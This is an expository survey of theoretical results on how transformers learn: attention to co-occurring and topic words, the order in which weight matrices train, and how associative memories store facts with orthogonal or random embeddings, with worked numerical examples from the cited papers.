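Li and colleagues tested joint training on documents of 100 to 150 words from 10 topics of 10 words, with mostly two to four topics per document. All matrices started near zero. During the first 400 steps, the value weights grew while the key and query weights stayed close to zero. From step 400 to step 1,000, the key and query weights grew while the norm of the value matrix levelled off. This order is expected when the initial weights are small. A four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia went through roughly the same two stages, in steps 0 to 100 and 100 to 400.

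The match with staged training is imperfect because the value matrix kept rotating in the second stage, although its norm barely changed. Li and colleagues also say that the two stages are usually not visible with default settings, so the curves are stronger evidence that this order can occur under joint training than that it normally does.

The solutions agreed better with the theory. In runs with Adam at a learning rate of 0.003 that produced a value matrix with nearly uniform blocks, the average attention weight was 0.0108 between different words of the same topic and 0.0069 between words of different topics. In runs at the same learning rate that produced a diagonal value matrix, the order was reversed, with 0.0019 for the same topic and 0.0026 for different topics. The average between copies of the same word in these runs was 0.092. The topic preference in attention therefore depends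 on which of the equally good value matrices training finds.

To test trained language models, Li and colleagues fitted a standard statistical topic model with 100 topics to Wikipedia text and kept only words central to a single topic. The table shows the average for pairs of different words from the same topic, divided by the average for pairs from different topics, so a value of 1 would mean no topic structure. The ratios come from the strictest selection of words, about 15 per topic for BERT.

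| Model | Embedding similarity (cosine) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT with random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The results for all five trained models go in the predicted direction in both columns. But words of the same topic also occur together often, so co-occurrence alone could be the cause. To check this in BERT, Li and colleagues compared 105 same-topic pairs with the 105 pairs that co-occur most often. The same-topic pairs had more similar embeddings (0.468 against 0.316), while the frequent pairs had slightly more attention between them (0.0075 against 0.0066). BERT's embeddings therefore seem to follow topics more closely, and its attention direct co-occurrence.

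### Which co-occurring words win the attention

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how attention changes during training instead of only describing its optimum. The model is trained on next-token prediction with cross-entropy loss. In the data, the next token $n$ determines the last token of the context, which supplies the query, and the probability $P(l \mid n)$ of each earlier token $l$. Several next tokens can share the same query, so the model needs the earlier tokens to tell them apart. An earlier token is distinct if it occurs with only one next token, and common if it occurs with several.

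The model has one attention layer without positional encoding. All weights start at zero, and the context is so long that each token's share of it equals the token's probability. If $z_l$ is the query's score for token $l$, all copies of $l$ together get a share of attention proportional to $P(l \mid n)\, e^{z_l}$, as in the letter model of Han and Ghoshdastidar, but with probabilities in place of counts.

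Suppose the query is "will" and the next token is either "bark" or "purr". Before "bark", the earlier words are 60 per cent "and", 30 per cent "dog" and 10 per cent "leash". Before "purr", "and" is just as frequent, but "dog" and "leash" never occur. At the start of training, attention matches the word frequencies, so "and" gets 60 per cent of it. Training then goes through three phases.

1. Common tokens lose attention. "And" is equally compatible with "bark" and "purr", so attention to it doesn't help to choose between them, and its score falls.
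2. Among the distinct tokens, the frequent ones pull ahead. The gradient of a score contains the token's current share of attention as a factor, which gives "dog" an advantage over "leash" from the start. With scores of $-2$ for "and", 1 for "dog" and 0.3 for "leash", the attention would be 8, 79 and 13 per cent.
3. The attention almost stops changing before "dog" has taken all of it. The gradient of a score also contains the prediction error, and this error shrinks as the output weights improve.

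For $K$ possible next tokens, a vocabulary of $M$ tokens and a learning rate $\eta_Y$ for the output weights, the slowdown begins after a time of order $K \ln M/\eta_Y$. From then on, attention changes only logarithmically with time. It never reaches a point of zero gradient, so the observed attention pattern has slowed down but not converged. A higher learning rate for the output weights makes the slowdown start earlier and leaves attention spread over more tokens.

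Tian and colleagues prove their theorem under the assumption that the output layer learns much faster than the attention layer. Small initial weights can produce this order of learning without that assumption. They also assume that the contexts of different next tokens overlap only weakly and that the vocabulary is far larger than $K^2$. They report the same dynamics in experiments on synthetic data and on WikiText.

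*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and Kailkhura, 2024) does not assume such a separation. The model must recognise whether two designated words occur together, a task similar to the AND task in Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments. Gradient flow trains three attention matrices and a linear output layer jointly from random initial weights. The query and key matrices remain separate, and attention keeps its softmax. Yang and colleagues prove that the training loss comes close to its minimum and that training divides into two phases by itself.

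Their proof uses a property they call automatic balancing of gradients. The losses on different training examples fall at almost the same rate, so no group of examples lags behind the average. The proof covers joint training, but for a much narrower task than that of Tian and colleagues, with two special words instead of a whole vocabulary of contexts.

### Three statistics of ordinary text

The results so far depend on an invented language, but Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, make no assumption about how the text is generated. They calculate how the first steps of gradient descent change the weights on any given collection of text, and express the result in terms of word statistics.

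The transformer has $L$ attention layers with residual connections, a causal mask and a learned score for each distance between two positions. It uses one-hot embeddings and has no feed-forward networks or normalisation. Each layer has a merged key-query matrix $W^{(l)}$ and a value matrix $V^{(l)}$, and a matrix $W_O$ produces the logits. All of these are trained jointly on the next-token cross-entropy loss.

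From here on, $T$ is the length of the context and $V$ without a superscript is the size of the vocabulary. Write $P(i)$ for the frequency of token $i$ and $P(j \mid i)$ for how often $j$ comes directly after it. The bigram statistic is

$$B_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \tfrac1V\right),$$

which is large if $i$ is frequent and $j$ often follows it. The interchangeability statistic $\Sigma = B^\top B$ is large for two frequent tokens that tend to follow the same words. The context statistic measures how often $j$ occurs anywhere before $i$:

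$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac1T \sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac1k \sum_{m=1}^{k} \Pr(x_{k+1} = i,\; x_m = j) \;-\; \mu_j ,$$

where $\mu_j$ makes each column average to zero. In TinyStories, "red" has high bigram values with "ball" and "truck", "happy" is interchangeable with "sad" and "excited", and the context of "fish" includes "pond" and "lake".

For the language with topics $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, all three statistics have the same block pattern because word order carries no information. The entries of $B$ and $\Phi$ are $1/16$ within a topic and $-1/16$ across topics, and $\Sigma = B/4$. From zero weights, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on next-token prediction sets $W_O$ to exactly $\eta B$, so the topics are already visible in the weights.

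After $s$ steps the leading terms are

$$W_O \approx s\eta\, B, \qquad V^{(l)} \approx \binom{s}{2} \eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top, \qquad W^{(l)} \approx \left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right) \eta^4\, Q .$$

The matrix $Q$ combines the other statistics. At each position in the text, $\Sigma\Phi$ gives every earlier token a score for how strongly it is associated with the token that actually comes next. The difference between this score and the average score, divided by the number of earlier tokens, is a contribution to the entry of $Q$ for the pair formed by the current token and the earlier one. $Q$ averages these contributions over the whole text. The model therefore learns to attend from each token to earlier tokens that have been good predictors of what follows it.

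The powers of $\eta$ reflect the familiar order in which the matrices start to move, with the output matrix in the first step, the value matrices in the second and the key-query matrices in the third. The gradients for the value and key-query matrices contain the matrices that moved earlier, so they are of order $\eta$ and $\eta^3$. Multiplying by the step size gives updates of order $\eta^2$ and $\eta^4$. With $\eta = 0.005$, the three coefficients after three steps are 0.015, 0.000075 and about $10^{-9}$. The formulas are the same in every layer because, at this stage, each layer receives little more than the original tokens through the residual connections.

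### How long the formulas provably hold

The theorem bounds the error of the three approximations by $3s^2\eta^2$, $12s^3\eta^3$ and $13s^5\eta^5T$, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. It requires $L \le \sqrt T/4$, a context of at least 60 tokens, a vocabulary of at least 500, and

$$s\eta \le \min\left(\frac{1}{12L},\; \frac{5}{8\sqrt T}\right).$$

For a context of 1,024 tokens, $\sqrt T = 32$, so the theorem covers at most eight layers. The number of steps times the step size, $s\eta$, can be at most 0.0195 for models with up to four layers and 0.0104 for eight. If the initial weights are random instead of zero, the step size must also be at least $1/T$. At the minimum step size of $1/1{,}024$, the theorem covers at most 20 steps for up to four layers and 10 for eight, and it covers fewer at larger step sizes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and this minimum step size,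 the standard deviation of the random weights must also stay below $2 \times 10^{-17}$, compared with a standard choice of 0.02.

Even within these 20 steps, the error bounds are more useful for some matrices than for others. At the last step, the permitted error is 6 per cent of the coefficient of $B$ for the output matrix, about half the coefficient of $\Phi^\top B^\top$ for the value matrices, and about 2,500 times the coefficient of $Q$ for the key-query matrices. The norm of $Q$ is below 100 at this context length, so a key-query matrix that had stayed at zero would also satisfy the bound. When the initial weights are zero, much smaller steps are possible, and the bound becomes informative once $s\eta$ is small enough. For realistic steps, evidence for the attention formula has to come from experiments.

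### How well the formulas fit in experiments

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their model on TinyStories, with 3,000 words and a context of 200 tokens. At a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem covers the first 5 of about 3,200 steps. They measured the cosine similarity between the actual weights and the leading terms at checkpoints through all 100 epochs. It never fell below 0.9995 for attention, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output matrix. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two matrices, not their size, but the match is still far better than the theorem guarantees.

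With a learning rate ten times higher, the model moved further from its starting point. All similarities were at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By epoch 100, the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing, to 5.35.

Im and colleagues measured how much each leading term contributes to this second model's predictions by removing it from one matrix at a time. The loss rose to 8.29 when the term was removed from the output matrix, to between 6.19 and 6.53 when it was removed from a single layer's value matrix, and never above 5.36 when it was removed from a key-query matrix. The formula describes the direction of the attention weights well at a stage when they still have almost no effect on the output.

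For the test on a real language model, Im and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. Pythia has feed-forward networks, normalisation and several heads per layer, and at 24 layers the theorem would require a context of at least 9,216 tokens. Its weights also have different dimensions from those in the formulas. They therefore fed in single tokens, recorded the vectors at each layer, and compared how strongly pairs of tokens were related in the model and in the leading terms. They calculated the leading terms from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

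Early in training, the agreement was very strong for the token vectors in all layers and for the attention weights in all layers but the first. It then declined gradually, starting in the earlier layers. For attention, the decline varied between heads. The heads in layer 13 soon differed widely in how closely they matched the formula, while those in layers 2 and 24 took longer to diverge. Results for the token vectors were very similar on FineWeb, a second collection of web text. The comparison on the large model is a looser test than the one on TinyStories, because it averages most of the attention results over heads and covers only relations between pairs of tokens. It still suggests that a large model starts from much the same word statistics as the simplified one, and that its layers and heads specialise afterwards.

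## Storing facts in weights, with orthogonal and random embeddings

A fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" links an input to an output, and a language model has to store that link in its weights. Most of the theory represents such links with an associative memory, a weight matrix that is a sum of outer products, each linking one input vector to one output vector. Whether the embeddings are orthogonal largely determines how many facts the matrix can store and how hard it is to prove that gradient descent stores them.

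### How a gradient step writes a fact

A lemma by Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, explains where the outer products come from. Let $e_x$ be the embedding of input $x$ and $u_y$ the output vector of token $y$. Both stay fixed, and only the $d \times d$ matrix $W$ between them trains. The logit for $y$ is $u_y^\top W e_x$, and under the cross-entropy loss the population gradient is

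$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{y} \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(\hat p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x)\big)\, u_y e_x^\top\Big],$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's prediction and $p$ the true distribution. Suppose that after "France" the model gives Paris too little probability and Rome too much. A step of gradient descent then adds a multiple of $u_{\text{Paris}}\, e_{\text{France}}^\top$ to $W$ and subtracts a multiple of $u_{\text{Rome}}\, e_{\text{France}}^\top$. Later steps only change the coefficients, so after any number of steps

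$$W = \alpha_0 W_0 + \sum_{x,y} \alpha_{xy}\, u_y e_x^\top .$$

The initial matrix $W_0$ matters little if it is random and $d$ is large, since it gives every pair a score near zero.

To read out a fact, the model multiplies $W$ by $e_x$ and picks the token whose output vector has the largest inner product with the result. Leaving out $W_0$, the score of $y$ is

$$u_y^\top W e_x = \sum_{x',y'} \alpha_{x'y'}\,(u_y^\top u_{y'})\,(e_{x'}^\top e_x).$$

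The loss is convex in $W$, so gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches the minimum. The loss is no longer convex when an attention layer is also trained, as in the two-layer copying model that Bietti and colleagues study using this lemma.

With orthogonal embeddings of length 1, every inner product in the score is 0 or 1, and the score of $y$ is exactly $\alpha_{xy}$. Storing a new fact leaves the scores of all other facts unchanged, so each coefficient can be tracked separately in a proof. But orthogonal embeddings allow at most $d$ inputs, so with $d = 1{,}000$ the matrix has a million weights but stores at most a thousand facts.

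### Random embeddings

Now draw every embedding as a random vector of length 1. Two such vectors are almost orthogonal: their inner product has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.03 for $d = 1{,}000$. Store $N$ facts with equal strength, each with its own answer $f(x)$, in the matrix $W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} e_x^\top$. The score of the correct answer to $x$ is

$$1 + \sum_{x' \ne x} (u_{f(x)}^\top u_{f(x')})\,(e_{x'}^\top e_x).$$

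The 1 is the signal, and the sum is interference from the other facts. Each term is a product of two numbers of size about $1/\sqrt d$, so it has standard deviation $1/d$, and the sum of nearly $N$ such terms has standard deviation $\sqrt N/d$. A wrong answer has a score with mean 0 and, if $N$ is much larger than $d$, almost the same standard deviation. The correct answer's score therefore exceeds that of any particular wrong answer by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2N}/d$. When $N$ is well below $d^2$, this standard deviation is much smaller than 1, so the correct answer reliably scores higher.

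For $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, this standard deviation is 0.14, and the lead is about seven times as large. But the correct answer must score higher than all 9,999 wrong answers. The largest of $N$ independent normal variables is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above their mean, or 4.3 here. A single score has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the highest wrong score for a question is about 0.43. The lowest of the 10,000 correct scores is about as far below 1, at 0.57, which is still above 0.43. The chance of any error among the 10,000 facts is below one in a thousand, even with the smaller terms that this estimate leaves out. With 20,000 facts, the highest wrong score for a question is 0.63 and the lowest correct score is 0.37, and the matrix gets roughly 1 per cent of its facts wrong.

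Correct scores stay on top as long as $2\sqrt{2 \ln N}\,\sqrt N/d < 1$, or

$$\frac{N \ln N}{d^2} < \frac18 .$$

The left-hand side is 0.092 for the 10,000 facts. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove a rigorous version with looser logarithms. They show that the matrix recalls every fact with high probability if $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times some power of $\ln N$. They also note that a single gradient step produces this matrix if the loss is minus the sum of the correct scores.

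Longer training can find a better matrix than the plain sum. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculate that the best possible matrix works up to $N \ln N/d^2 = 1/2$, four times the limit for the plain sum. For $d = 1{,}000$, the two limits correspond to about 46,500 and 13,200 facts. In the plain sum, the correct scores vary widely, so their average must be high enough that even the lowest exceeds the wrong scores. In the best matrix, the correct scores all lie just above the largest wrong score, so their average can be half as high relative to the interference. Since interference grows with $\sqrt N$, the best matrix can store about four times as many facts.

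Giorlandino and colleagues derived the limit for a modified problem in which every input has its own separate set of wrong answers. Barnfield and colleagues have since proved the same limit for the original problem. The limit holds as $d$ tends to infinity, and convergence is slow. At the dimensions in their experiments, matrices trained on cross-entropy stored more than the formula predicts.

### Shared answers and rare facts

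These calculations assume that each fact has its own answer. If many inputs share a few answers, the interference is much larger. Take the same 10,000 inputs and $d = 1{,}000$, but only five possible answers with 2,000 inputs each. The score of a wrong answer then contains 2,000 terms that include the inner product of its output vector with itself, so only the input embeddings make these terms small. Each term has standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$ instead of $1/d$, and their sum has standard deviation 1.4. The correct answer gets the same interference from the other inputs in its group. It leads a wrong answer by 1 on average, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2. The plain sum can therefore store a number of inputs proportional to $d$, not $d^2$, when the number of answers is fixed.

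Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, analyse this case for inputs of unequal frequency. The $x$-th most common input has probability proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, which is a common model of word frequencies. If the matrix stores roughly the $d$ most common inputs at equal strength, the error after $T$ training examples is, up to constants and logarithms,

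$$d^{-(\alpha - 1)} + T^{-(1 - 1/\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the error is $1/d + 1/\sqrt T$. The first term comes from inputs beyond rank $d$, which the matrix has no room to store and which have a total probability of about $1/d$. The second comes from inputs beyond rank $\sqrt T$, which mostly never appear in training, because an input of rank $x$ appears about $T/x^2$ times. Halving both terms takes twice the dimension and four times the data. Cabannes and colleagues prove that no other fixed choice of storage strengths improves on the first term for every assignment of answers.

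One gradient step on a large batch does much worse, because it stores each fact with a strength proportional to its frequency. The strength at rank $x$ is about $x^{-2}$, while interference from the most common inputs is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the strength exceeds the interference only up to rank about $d^{1/4}$. For $d = 10{,}000$ that means about 10 inputs instead of about 10,000, again up to constants and logarithms, and the error falls only as $d^{-1/4}$.

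Stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can correct this imbalance. For $M$ possible answers, Cabannes and colleagues approximate the effect of seeing a fact once as an increase in its strength $q$ of

$$\frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{q}/M},$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. With $M = 5$ and $\gamma = 10$, the first encounter raises the strength from 0 to 8.3 and the second adds only 0.01. A fact that appears a hundred times reaches 9.1, so it is hardly stronger than a fact that appears once. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the strengths after one and a hundred encounters are 0.08 and 3.5, and the frequent fact drowns out the rare one.

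The approximation works when $d$ is at least the number of inputs. In smaller dimensions, a large step can overwrite facts already stored in the matrix, though Cabannes and colleagues still find large steps beneficial. Large steps can also make training oscillate. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) studies an alternative optimiser, Muon, on this kind of memory.

### Facts about a subject and a relation

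A question about a fact usually has a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital", which can appear anywhere in a sentence. Nichani and colleagues model this as a task with $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, and so $SR$ facts. Each sequence contains one subject and one relation at random positions, random noise tokens elsewhere, and an end-of-sequence token that supplies the query. The model must predict the answer. Each relation has at most $D$ possible answers, and no two relations share an answer.

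Two constructions use a one-layer transformer with softmax attention and random embeddings. In both, each of several heads attends only to its own share of the subjects and relations, not to the noise.

The first construction has no feed-forward network. The output weights link "France" to every answer about France, and "capital" to every capital. Relations never share answers, so only Paris is in both groups. When the model adds the two contributions, Paris scores about 2, while Rome and the president of France score about 1. Up to logarithms, the construction needs an embedding dimension of at least $\max(R, D)$. The number of heads times the dimension of each head must be at least $S + R$.

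In the second construction, attention passes on only the sum of the two embeddings, and the feed-forward network stores the facts. A linear map could not store an answer for each pair separately, since $W(e_s + e_r) = We_s + We_r$. The network's nonlinearity removes this limit and reduces interference. Its random hidden neurons can approximate a memory in which a power $(e_x^\top e_{x'})^k$ replaces the inner product. If two inputs have an inner product of 0.03, the square is 0.0009 and the cube is about 0.00003, so higher powers let the network store more facts. A network with $m$ hidden neurons can store all $SR$ facts once $md$ exceeds $SR$ by logarithmic factors. The attention heads still need a total dimension of about $S + R$ to filter out the noise.

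The feed-forward construction needs fewer weights when relations have many possible answers. With 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 100 answers per relation, there are 10,000 facts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the attention-only construction needs about $1{,}010 \times 100 = 101{,}000$ weights to store them, and the feed-forward construction needs about 10,000. The attention-only construction comes close to one weight per fact only if there are at least as many relations as answers per relation.

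If each weight has limited precision, no model can store many more facts than it has weights. Even a model that has already learned which answers belong to each relation needs $\log_2 D$ bits per fact, where $D$ is the number of possible answers, so eight possible answers require 3 bits. Nichani and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the total number of bits, and their constructions match it up to logarithmic factors.

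These are expressivity results, since the proofs choose the weights by hand, apart from random hidden neurons. To study training, Nichani and colleagues trained models of many shapes on random facts and searched for the largest dataset each could learn with 99 per cent accuracy. The number of facts in that dataset grew linearly with the total number of weights. On a dataset of 1,024 facts, feed-forward weights could replace attention weights without losing accuracy, as long as enough attention weights remained to filter out the noise.

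### Why the relation comes first

Nichani and colleagues prove their training theorem for a simpler model with linear attention instead of softmax, no feed-forward network, a merged key-query matrix and a merged output-value matrix. The embeddings are orthogonal, so $d$ equals the size of the vocabulary. Gradient flow trains both matrices jointly on the population cross-entropy loss, starting from small positive weights balanced between them. They prove that the loss converges to zero.

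Nichani and colleagues also prove that the model learns the relations first if there are many more subjects than relations. Suppose all facts are equally common. Each relation then appears in a fraction $1/R$ of the sequences and each subject in only $1/S$, so a relation's weights receive a larger gradient on average. At some point the model predicts the answer from the relation alone, while the weights for subjects and noise are still close to zero. It answers the question about the capital of France with some country's capital. They call this a hallucination because the answer is plausible but wrong.

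In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss started at $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$, the value for guessing among all 32 answers. It then plateaued near $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, the value for guessing among the 8 answers to the right relation, before falling to zero. The theorem requires $S \ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$, or at least 128 subjects here, so the plateau also occurs well outside its conditions. A model with one softmax head and random embeddings went through a similar intermediate stage.

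The training theorem assumes orthogonal embeddings, so there is no interference between facts during gradient flow, and the matrices have far more weights than facts. It doesn't apply to the capacity constructions, which rely on random embeddings to store more facts than there are dimensions. The theorem shows that the model learns all the facts, but not that training can store them in close to the minimum number of weights.

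### Training with random embeddings and finite data

Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, prove a training result that accounts for interference and limited data. Their task has no relations. Each sequence has $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, and one token at a random position is informative. The label is that token's partner under a fixed one-to-one map, so there are $V$ facts to learn. From here on, $N$ is the number of training sequences, not facts.

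The model has one softmax attention head and random embeddings of dimension $d$. A fixed trigger vector added to the informative token's key marks that token, as an earlier layer might do. The model must learn both to attend to the trigger and to store the $V$ facts. After the attention, one version has a single $d \times d$ output matrix, and the other has a feed-forward network with $m$ hidden neurons, whose first layer stays at its random initial weights.

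The output and key-query matrices start at zero, and all three steps of training use the same $N$ sequences:

1. a small step on the output matrix;
2. a large step on the key-query matrix;
3. a large step on the output matrix.

This output–attention–output order also worked for Han and Ghoshdastidar, for the same reason. The first step links each label to every token in its sequences, but most strongly to its true partner, which appears in all of them. The second step uses this difference to turn attention towards the trigger, so the third only has to store the facts.

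Most of the proof therefore concerns the second step. Vural and colleagues show that test accuracy tends to 1 as $V$ grows if

$$\frac{1}{VL^2} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{N\sqrt L\, d \min(d, L)} + \frac{1}{N\sqrt{Vd}\, \min(d, L)} + \frac{1}{N d \sqrt m},$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out powers of $\ln V$. The left-hand side is the signal, meaning the pull of attention towards the trigger. The factor $1/V$ comes from the fact that each token is informative in only one of $V$ sequences on average. One factor of $1/L$ comes from each of the first two steps, because uniform attention gives the informative token only $1/L$ of the weight.

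The terms on the right pull attention towards particular tokens regardless of their position. The first is random error in the gradient, caused by finite data. The second comes from the average of all token embeddings, which is not exactly zero. Centring the embeddings, perhaps through normalisation, could reduce this term, but Vural and colleagues leave this open. The third comes from the random first layer of the feed-forward network and disappears in the version without one.

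The theorem also requires the sequences to be shorter than the vocabulary, with $L = V^c$ for some $c$ between 0 and 1. The number of training sequences must be at least of order $V \ln V$, so that every fact appears, but much smaller than $VL$. The model must have enough capacity, which means $d^2 \gtrsim V$ without the feed-forward network and $md \gtrsim V$ with it. The feed-forward version also requires a polynomial activation function and a lower limit on $d$. Vural and colleagues suspect that these last two requirements are needed only because training stops after three steps.

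### What longer sequences cost

When the feed-forward noise is the largest term on the right, the condition simplifies to

$$N d \sqrt m \;\gtrsim\; V L^2 .$$

Doubling the sequence length multiplies the right-hand side by four. To compensate, one can quadruple the number of training sequences $N$, which takes eight times as many tokens because each sequence is twice as long. One can instead quadruple the embedding dimension $d$, double both $N$ and $d$, or make the feed-forward network sixteen times wider. Increasing the width $m$ helps only until it approaches $d^2 L$ or $dV$, where one of the other noise terms dominates.

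The same formula gives the number of weights needed as the vocabulary grows. The table omits logarithms and assumes that $m$ is proportional to $d^2$ and that there are just enough sequences for every fact to appear.

| Sequence length | Feed-forward weights needed | Increase when the vocabulary doubles |
|---|---|---|
| $V^{0.25}$ | $V$ | 2 times |
| $V^{0.5}$ | $V^{1.5}$ | 2.8 times |
| $V^{0.75}$ | $V^{2.25}$ | 4.8 times |

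When sequences are short, the number of facts determines how large the network must be, and three gradient steps reach the best possible capacity. When they are longer, most of the extra weights are used to find the informative token. Vural and colleagues ran the three steps on models of many sizes, and the measured growth rates matched the predictions for all three lengths. With $L \approx V^{0.5}$, increasing the number of sequences to $V^{1.5}$ brought the required size back to about $V$. Widening the feed-forward network to $m \approx d^3$ instead allowed a smaller $d$ but increased the total number of weights.

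Without the feed-forward network, the second noise term is the bottleneck, and the requirement becomes

$$d^2 \;\gtrsim\; \max\left(V,\; \frac{V^{2/3} L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}}\right).$$

If $L$ is close to $V$ and there are only about $V \ln V$ sequences, $d$ has to grow in proportion to $V$, so random embeddings lose their capacity advantage over orthogonal ones. With $V^{1.5}$ sequences, $d^2$ only has to grow as $V^{4/3}$. In experiments, Vural and colleagues measured exponents of $d^2$ of 2.02 and 1.42, close to the theoretical 2 and 1.33. They took these measurements where accuracy reached between 10 and 15 per cent, whereas the theorem describes accuracy close to 100 per cent.

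### Which methods the lower bound covers

The condition is sufficient for learning, but a different method might need less data, so Vural and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It covers any method that uses only the label of each training sequence and noisy versions of the mean and second moments of its embedded tokens. The gradient for the key-query matrix at the start of training depends on the same kind of information. The bound doesn't cover methods that process the tokens one by one, or that use the data again after attention has changed.

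According to the full theorem in the appendix, such methods fail with substantial probability if $N$ is below the order of

$$V \max\left(1, \frac{L}{d^2}\right),$$

leaving out logarithms. The short version in the main text has a minimum in place of the maximum, which makes it a weaker statement. The full bound supports a trade-off between data and embedding dimension, but only when $d^2$ is smaller than $L$. In the version without a feed-forward network, $d^2$ must be at least $V$ and $L$ is smaller than $V$, so the bound merely requires about as many sequences as there are facts. If $L$ is close to $V$ and $d^2$ is close to $V$ too, the three-step theorem asks for about $V^{1.75}$ sequences. No proof shows whether a better method could do with fewer.

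In experiments, longer training reduces the required embedding dimension. Vural and colleagues trained the version without a feed-forward network for 16 passes over the data, using the optimiser Adam and layer normalisation. With $L$ close to $V$, the required embedding dimension after the first pass grew about as fast as the three-step theory predicts, and after further passes its growth was close to the best possible, $d^2 \propto V$. More data and shorter sequences still helped at every stage, so the trade-off persisted, but with different exponents.

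Smaller batches also improved capacity, but possibly only because they allowed more updates. Over 16 passes, reducing the batch size from $N/2$ to $N/16$ increases the number of updates from 32 to 256.

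## Learning which tokens to attend to

In the fact-recall task of Vural and colleagues, long sequences make learning harder mainly because the model has to find the informative token. In simpler tasks that isolate this problem, the answer depends on a few of many positions and takes little computation once the model has found them. The tasks differ in what identifies these positions. The query may specify them, they may be the same in every input, or the relevant token may have a recognisable feature.

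### Positions named in the query

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a task whose input is $T$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and a random set $y$ of $q$ positions. The target is the average of the tokens at those positions, $\frac1q \sum_{i \in y} x_i$. For example, if $y = \{4, 90, 151\}$, the model must output $(x_4 + x_{90} + x_{151})/3$.

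The model has one softmax attention head with a merged key-query matrix and a value matrix. Positional encodings are concatenated to each token rather than added to it. In the simplest version, the encodings are one-hot, and the query has a 1 for every position in $y$. Gradient descent trains both matrices jointly from zero on the population squared loss.

The data treat all positions and all coordinates alike, so two numbers describe the whole of training. The value matrix is always $\alpha$ times the identity on the token coordinates, and the key-query matrix gives each position in $y$ a score that is higher by $C$ than the scores of the others. Together the chosen positions get a share $r$ of the attention, and the loss is

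$$L = \frac d2 \left[ \frac{(\alpha r - 1)^2}{q} + \frac{\alpha^2 (1-r)^2}{T-q} \right], \qquad r = \frac{q}{q + (T-q)\,e^{-C}} .$$

For $d = 1$, $q = 1$ and $T = 10$, this is the loss in the game with ten cards and one star.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues use $T = 200$, $q = 3$ and $d = 5$, for which the formula gives an initial loss of 0.833. With uniform attention, the best output weight is $\alpha = 1$, which lowers the loss only to 0.821. The rest of the improvement has to come from attention. But if $\alpha$ grows too large, so does the output, and moving attention away from the correct tokens can then reduce the error. The proof shows that $\alpha$ stays small enough to prevent this, so $C$ keeps rising.

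The theorem requires $2 \le q < T/4$ and a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/(20d^2)$. The loss falls below $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $T^2 d/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

One-hot encodings need a coordinate for every position. A second theorem covers random, nearly orthogonal encodings, which need only about $q \ln T$ coordinates. The model draws new encodings for every input, and the theorem applies to its average output over these draws. The reduction is large only for long sequences; the experiment still used 170 coordinates for 200 positions. Random encodings also help with inputs longer than those used in training. When the training loss at length $T_1$ is $\varepsilon$, the loss at a greater length $T_2$ is at most of order $(T_2/T_1)^2 \varepsilon$, provided the encodings have enough coordinates for the longer sequence. In experiments, models trained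 on 200 tokens with random encodings also solved the task for 250 to 400 tokens, while models with fixed encodings still had clearly positive error.

### In what sense fully connected networks fail

A fully connected network receives all tokens as one long list of $Td$ numbers, followed by the chosen positions. Wang and colleagues prove that if its first layer has fewer than $Td$ neurons, its expected squared error is at least

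$$\frac{T-q}{Tq(T-1)} .$$

This is because the first layer then maps some change in the tokens to zero, so it cannot affect any later layer, even though the correct answer depends on that change for some choices of $y$. The argument holds for any depth and activation function.

In the experimental setting, this means that a fully connected network needs at least 1,000 neurons in its first layer to get an error below 0.0017, while the transformer has a width of 175. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.67, so the theorem rules out a perfect solution by a narrower fully connected network, but not a very good approximation. The theorem is also about expressivity, so it doesn't show that gradient descent fails on a fully connected network with a wide enough first layer.

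### Positions that never change

If the relevant positions are the same in every input, the model can store them in its weights, and no query has to specify them. An early result of this kind concerns vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Provably Learn Spatial Structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) assumes that the patches fall into fixed groups and that patches in the same group have similar features. It proves that a one-layer model whose attention depends only on position learns which patches belong together. Wang and colleagues object that the proof needs initial weights close to the target pattern, which they consider infeasible in practice.

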